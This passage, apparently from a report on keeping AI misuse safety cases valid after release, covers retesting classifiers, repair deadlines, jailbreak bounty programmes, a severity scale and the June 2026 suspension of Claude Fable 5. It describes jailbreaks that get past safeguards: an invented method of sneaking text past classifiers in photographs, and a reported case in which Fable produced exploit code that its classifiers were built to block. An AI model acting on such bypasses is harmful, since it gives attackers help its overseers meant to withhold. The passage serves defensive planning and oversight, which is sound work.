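| The number of other open entries | What nobody has tested | How the repaired version performed |

Publishing the sample size or the review date barely helps an attacker, so security is a poor reason for leaving them out. The third column needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise keep a finding secret forever by never finishing the repair. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern with its contractor gap, which it closed in April and published in August.

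Readers still have to trust that the summary is faithful to the annex. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose, on the condition that it hadn't left out the worst ones. An outside reviewer who has read both the summary and the annex can test that assumption. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists sections on redactions and on how the company selects external reviewers. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

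The reviewer's statement should cover the omissions as well as the published text. It could confirm, for example, that the annex contains seven open entries, that the summary counts all seven, and that each omitted detail would help an attacker. Companies should also make corrections visible. In the Astra system card's dated changelog, OpenAI (2026) reported on 22 September that it had corrected its health-evaluation scores after finding a misconfiguration. A similar log for residual risks would let readers see when a company closed an entry, extended a deadline or changed a severity rating, even if the technical details stayed restricted.

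## Keeping the safety case valid after release

A public log of corrections is useful only if the developer keeps looking for things to correct. Every result in a safety case describes one version of a system, attacked by particular people using the methods they knew at the time. After release, the system, the attackers and the methods all change.

### Why results expire

The number of attackers usually changes most after release. Suppose one person in a thousand would find a universal jailbreak after a week of trying. If 200 testers each work for a week, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will find one. If 10,000 members of the public try equally hard after release, about ten will succeed, even though the safeguards are no weaker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* adds that these people may not want to harm anyone, but a novice attacker can use whatever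 they share.

The developer changes the system too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, then version 5.1, then version 5.2 on 9 November, according to headlines listed beside MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). If the same classifiers guard a new model, some of their test results may carry over, but results that depended on the old model's refusals won't. A probe needs retraining because the new model's activations are different.

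Changes that help ordinary users also need retesting. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, it checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful content and research that could be used for harm.

The table gives the minimum testing that each change should trigger, using the rounds from the release plan.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
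|---|---|---|
| New model behind the same classifiers | Results that relied on the old model's refusals or mistakes; every probe | All rounds, starting with fixed test sets |
| Retrained classifier | Block rate and flag rate | Fixed test sets, automated search, shadow deployment |
| Higher blocking threshold | Block rate | Fixed test sets; a check of past attacks that scored between the old and new thresholds |
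| Lower blocking threshold | Flag rate | Shadow deployment |
| New file type or channel | Coverage table | Internal experts, then outside testers |
| New transcriber or text-recognition software | Results for speech or writing in pictures | Fixed test sets for that channel |
| New tool, such as email | The set of harmful requests | Internal experts, with new requests |
| Changed identity checks | The estimated cost of a ban | Ban evaluation |
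| Newly published attack method | The claim that testers knew what attackers know | Automated search with that method on every channel |
| Credible report of a universal jailbreak | Evasion times and the uplift estimate | Internal experts at once; outside testers after the repair |
| Six months without any change | The assumption that attackers haven't improved | Outside testers |

The last row is the easiest to neglect, because no engineer has done anything that would prompt a test.

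### Three policies and a one-month limit

The misuse safety case relies on three policies. The developer tests the assistant before release and withholds it if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testing for as long as the assistant is available. If the developer predicts from an evaluation that the risk will cross the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

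The paper isn't consistent about when the month starts. One version of its claim tree counts from when the developer identifies risk rising towards the threshold, and another counts from when the developer identifies risk above it. Under the second version, the assistant could remain too dangerous for a month while the developer kept all its promises. The argument works only if the developer forecasts the risk at least a month ahead and acts on the forecast.

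Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, and it would be far too long for a threat that takes only days.

A developer can check its own limit with a simple condition. Let $L$ be the time from a jailbreak's first appearance until risk crosses the threshold, $D$ the time until the developer detects it, and $R$ the time the developer then needs to respond. The developer is in time if

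$$D + R < L$$

In the paper's simulation, $L$ is three months. If responding takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. A promise about $R$ alone is therefore incomplete, because a jailbreak can circulate privately for months before the developer hears of it.

The daily retraining in the paper's example can slow attackers down while engineers prepare a better repair. But each update changes the classifier, so the fixed test sets have to run automatically every day.

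### A timeline for one repair

The invented timeline below continues the example of the picture gap, in which no classifier received words that appeared in photographs. The risk owner had accepted the gap until 23 November while engineers connected text-recognition software to the text classifier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Someone posts a reliable picture method in a private forum | |
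| 26 October | A bounty report describes the method and staff reproduce it | 0 |
| 27 October | The uplift model predicts that risk will cross the threshold on 15 January; the owner reopens the entry | 1 |
| 28 October | The owner switches off photo uploads for free accounts | 2 |
| 6 November | Engineers finish the first repair in a test build | 11 |
| 9 November | 14 of 40 new variants get through, most of them handwritten | 14 |
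| 17 November | Engineers finish a second repair | 22 |
| 18 November | None of 40 fresh variants gets through; shadow deployment starts | 23 |
| 25 November | The flag rate has stayed within its limit, so the repair goes live and uploads return; outside testers start a new round | 30 |

The first repair was ready after 11 days, well within the 30-day limit, but it failed its retest, and the second repair used up all the remaining time. Shadow deployment takes a week and the retest takes a day, so the second repair had to be ready by day 22. If it had failed too, the owner would have had to leave uploads switched off. She should set the date for that decision when the 30 days begin, before engineers ask for more time.

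Even though all 40 independent attempts in the retest failed, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, so outside testers attack the repaired version next.

Detection took 11 days in this example. The developer could have learned of the method as late as 16 December and still had 30 days before the predicted crossing. If the same method had made harm possible within a week, even switching off uploads on 28 October would have come too late.

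Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. A useful drill would be to send a harmless planted report on a Friday evening and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off a channel.

### How new findings reach the developer

A standing bounty gives people a reason to report what they find, but somebody has to read the reports promptly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic also promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

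Traffic monitoring can find methods that nobody reports, provided the records still exist. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this hurts customer relations. In the timeline, 30 days of records would cover everything since the method appeared. If the bounty report had arrived on 16 December, records from before 16 November would be gone, and the developer couldn't tell who had used the method in its first month unless it had kept suspicious conversations for longer.

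Other findings come from researchers who have no contract with the developer. In computer security, the standard practice for handling such findings is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, gives the maker time to repair it (90 days is a common limit), and then publishes. Without a deadline, the maker could ignore the report. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far such methods can help with AI safeguards.

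A developer that adopts this practice should state where to send reports, what testing it permits, how quickly it will reply and when the finder may publish. A bounty contract is a poor substitute if it always requires the finder to get permission before publishing, as Anthropic's does.

When several reports arrive together, the developer also needs a way to rank them. Anthropic has turned the four-part rating it was developing with other companies into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up the four scores to get a level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when no near-term fix exists or when the jailbreak can be combined with another open finding.

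Severity ratings also go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Ratings can also rise. A method can score zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public, so a leak should prompt a new rating.

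It is reasonable to judge a single jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond other available tools, since an attacker gains little from one that offers nothing new. But companies could use this measure to excuse a general decline in safeguards. If several companies' models all give the same harmful help, each company can rate its own jailbreak as harmless because attackers could get that help from a competitor's model.

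### Where the comparison with software bugs fails

If a program crashes because it doesn't check the length of a file name, adding the check fixes the flaw for every file name. Developers can rarely fix a classifier so completely, because retraining may cover only the reported phrasing. Anthropic similarly says in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks.

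It is better to record the date of a jailbreak's repair and the results of retesting, on both new variants and harmless requests, than to mark the report only as "fixed".

Publishing a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix helps attackers without giving customers a way to protect themselves. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that public vulnerability reports help defenders more than attackers, which makes sense when readers can install a patch or change a setting. A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, so the finder should warn those companies before publishing.

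An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace a classifier for everyone at once, whereas a software maker has to wait for customers to install a patch, and some never do. The AI developer loses this advantage if it releases the model's weights, because it can't update copies that other people run.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how quickly a dispute over one finding can take a model offline. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strict safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

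According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

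Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The department cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

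The order was a response to a jailbreak report. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government saw the finding as a way to give Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed this, saying the potential jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company also tested other models and found that less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

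In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic lists developing exploits among the activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The company may be right that attackers gained nothing, but the classifiers seem to have missed something they were built to block.

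On the draft severity scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain rates CJS-0, so by Anthropic's account this finding would probably count as informational. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and most of the public technical detail comes from the company, which had a strong interest in showing that the finding was minor. Anthropic is also the source of the report that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

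On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department's letter didn't mention Fable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government had approved. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

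Officials had wanted Anthropic to close the bypass, and they also wanted a procedure for avoiding similar problems, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic се споразумя с администрацията на Тръмп*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and to report malicious activity, according to the final letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company separately promised designated government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards.

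Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or give results for variants of the technique, so readers can't tell whether the classifier learned the general idea or only Amazon's version of it.

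The repair took less than the month allowed in the misuse safety case, but both models were unavailable to most users throughout. The public accounts also don't separate the engineering work from the negotiations, so it is unclear how quickly the company could make such a repair while keeping a model in service.

Anthropic objected that if the whole industry had to recall models over one narrow jailbreak, all new releases would essentially stop. Its argument is strong if every current safeguard is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, as the company says. But an official who receives a report of one jailbreak can't immediately tell how much more the same method might unlock. Both sides would benefit from agreeing before release on what counts as a serious finding and how long the developer has to respond.

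The order rested on the Commerce Department's claim that giving someone access to a model is an export, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as novel. Whatever its legal merits, the order took effect immediately and gave Anthropic no response period. A safety case that assumes a month to respond should therefore also cover what happens if a regulator allows less.

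### When a finding has no quick repair

The developer has five main options, and it can combine them.

| Option | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the threshold | The classifier gives the attack a score just below the current threshold | More blocked requests from legitimate users |
| Restrict a channel | The attack depends on one kind of input | Everyone who needs that channel loses it |
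| Restrict a user group | The developer can reliably identify lower-risk users | Excluded users lose access, and identity checks cost time and privacy |
| Accept with conditions | Expected harm is small and someone can detect a change | Some attacks succeed while the repair is unfinished |
| Withdraw the model | Serious harm could happen before a narrower measure works | All users lose the model |

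Tightening a threshold is often the quickest option, but it blocks more legitimate requests each day it stays in place. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, the lower threshold would stop 120 more attacks over a 30-day repair but block about 270,000 more legitimate requests. That might be worthwhile for severe harms. It would not help with the picture gap, because the classifier never received the words.

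Restricting a channel works there. The developer could switch off uploads only for new accounts, so that fewer blind users lose them. It would then have to check whether attackers were buying or stealing established accounts.

The partial return of Mythos 5, for example, restricted access by user group. Approved American institutions could resume work after two weeks, while many foreign governments, companies and consumers didn't know when they would get access. Such restrictions raise the question of who chooses the users. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters.

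An owner who accepts the risk for a limited time should also set a limit on how much harm the developer will tolerate during that time, such as a number of confirmed harmful answers, and decide in advance which restriction will follow if the total exceeds it. Otherwise, each new incident will lead to an argument about whether the situation is bad enough to act.

Withdrawing the model is the most disruptive option, and it can't undo the harm from answers attackers already have. It also takes the model away from people who use it for defence. Withdrawal is less disruptive if users have something else to switch to, as Anthropic's customers did in June, when its other models remained available.

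A developer can restrict access more narrowly only if it has built the controls to do so. The June order restricted access for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users, so Americans with no connection to the dispute lost access too. Before release, a developer should test whether it can switch off one channel, one account type or one country without shutting down everything else, and measure how long each takes.
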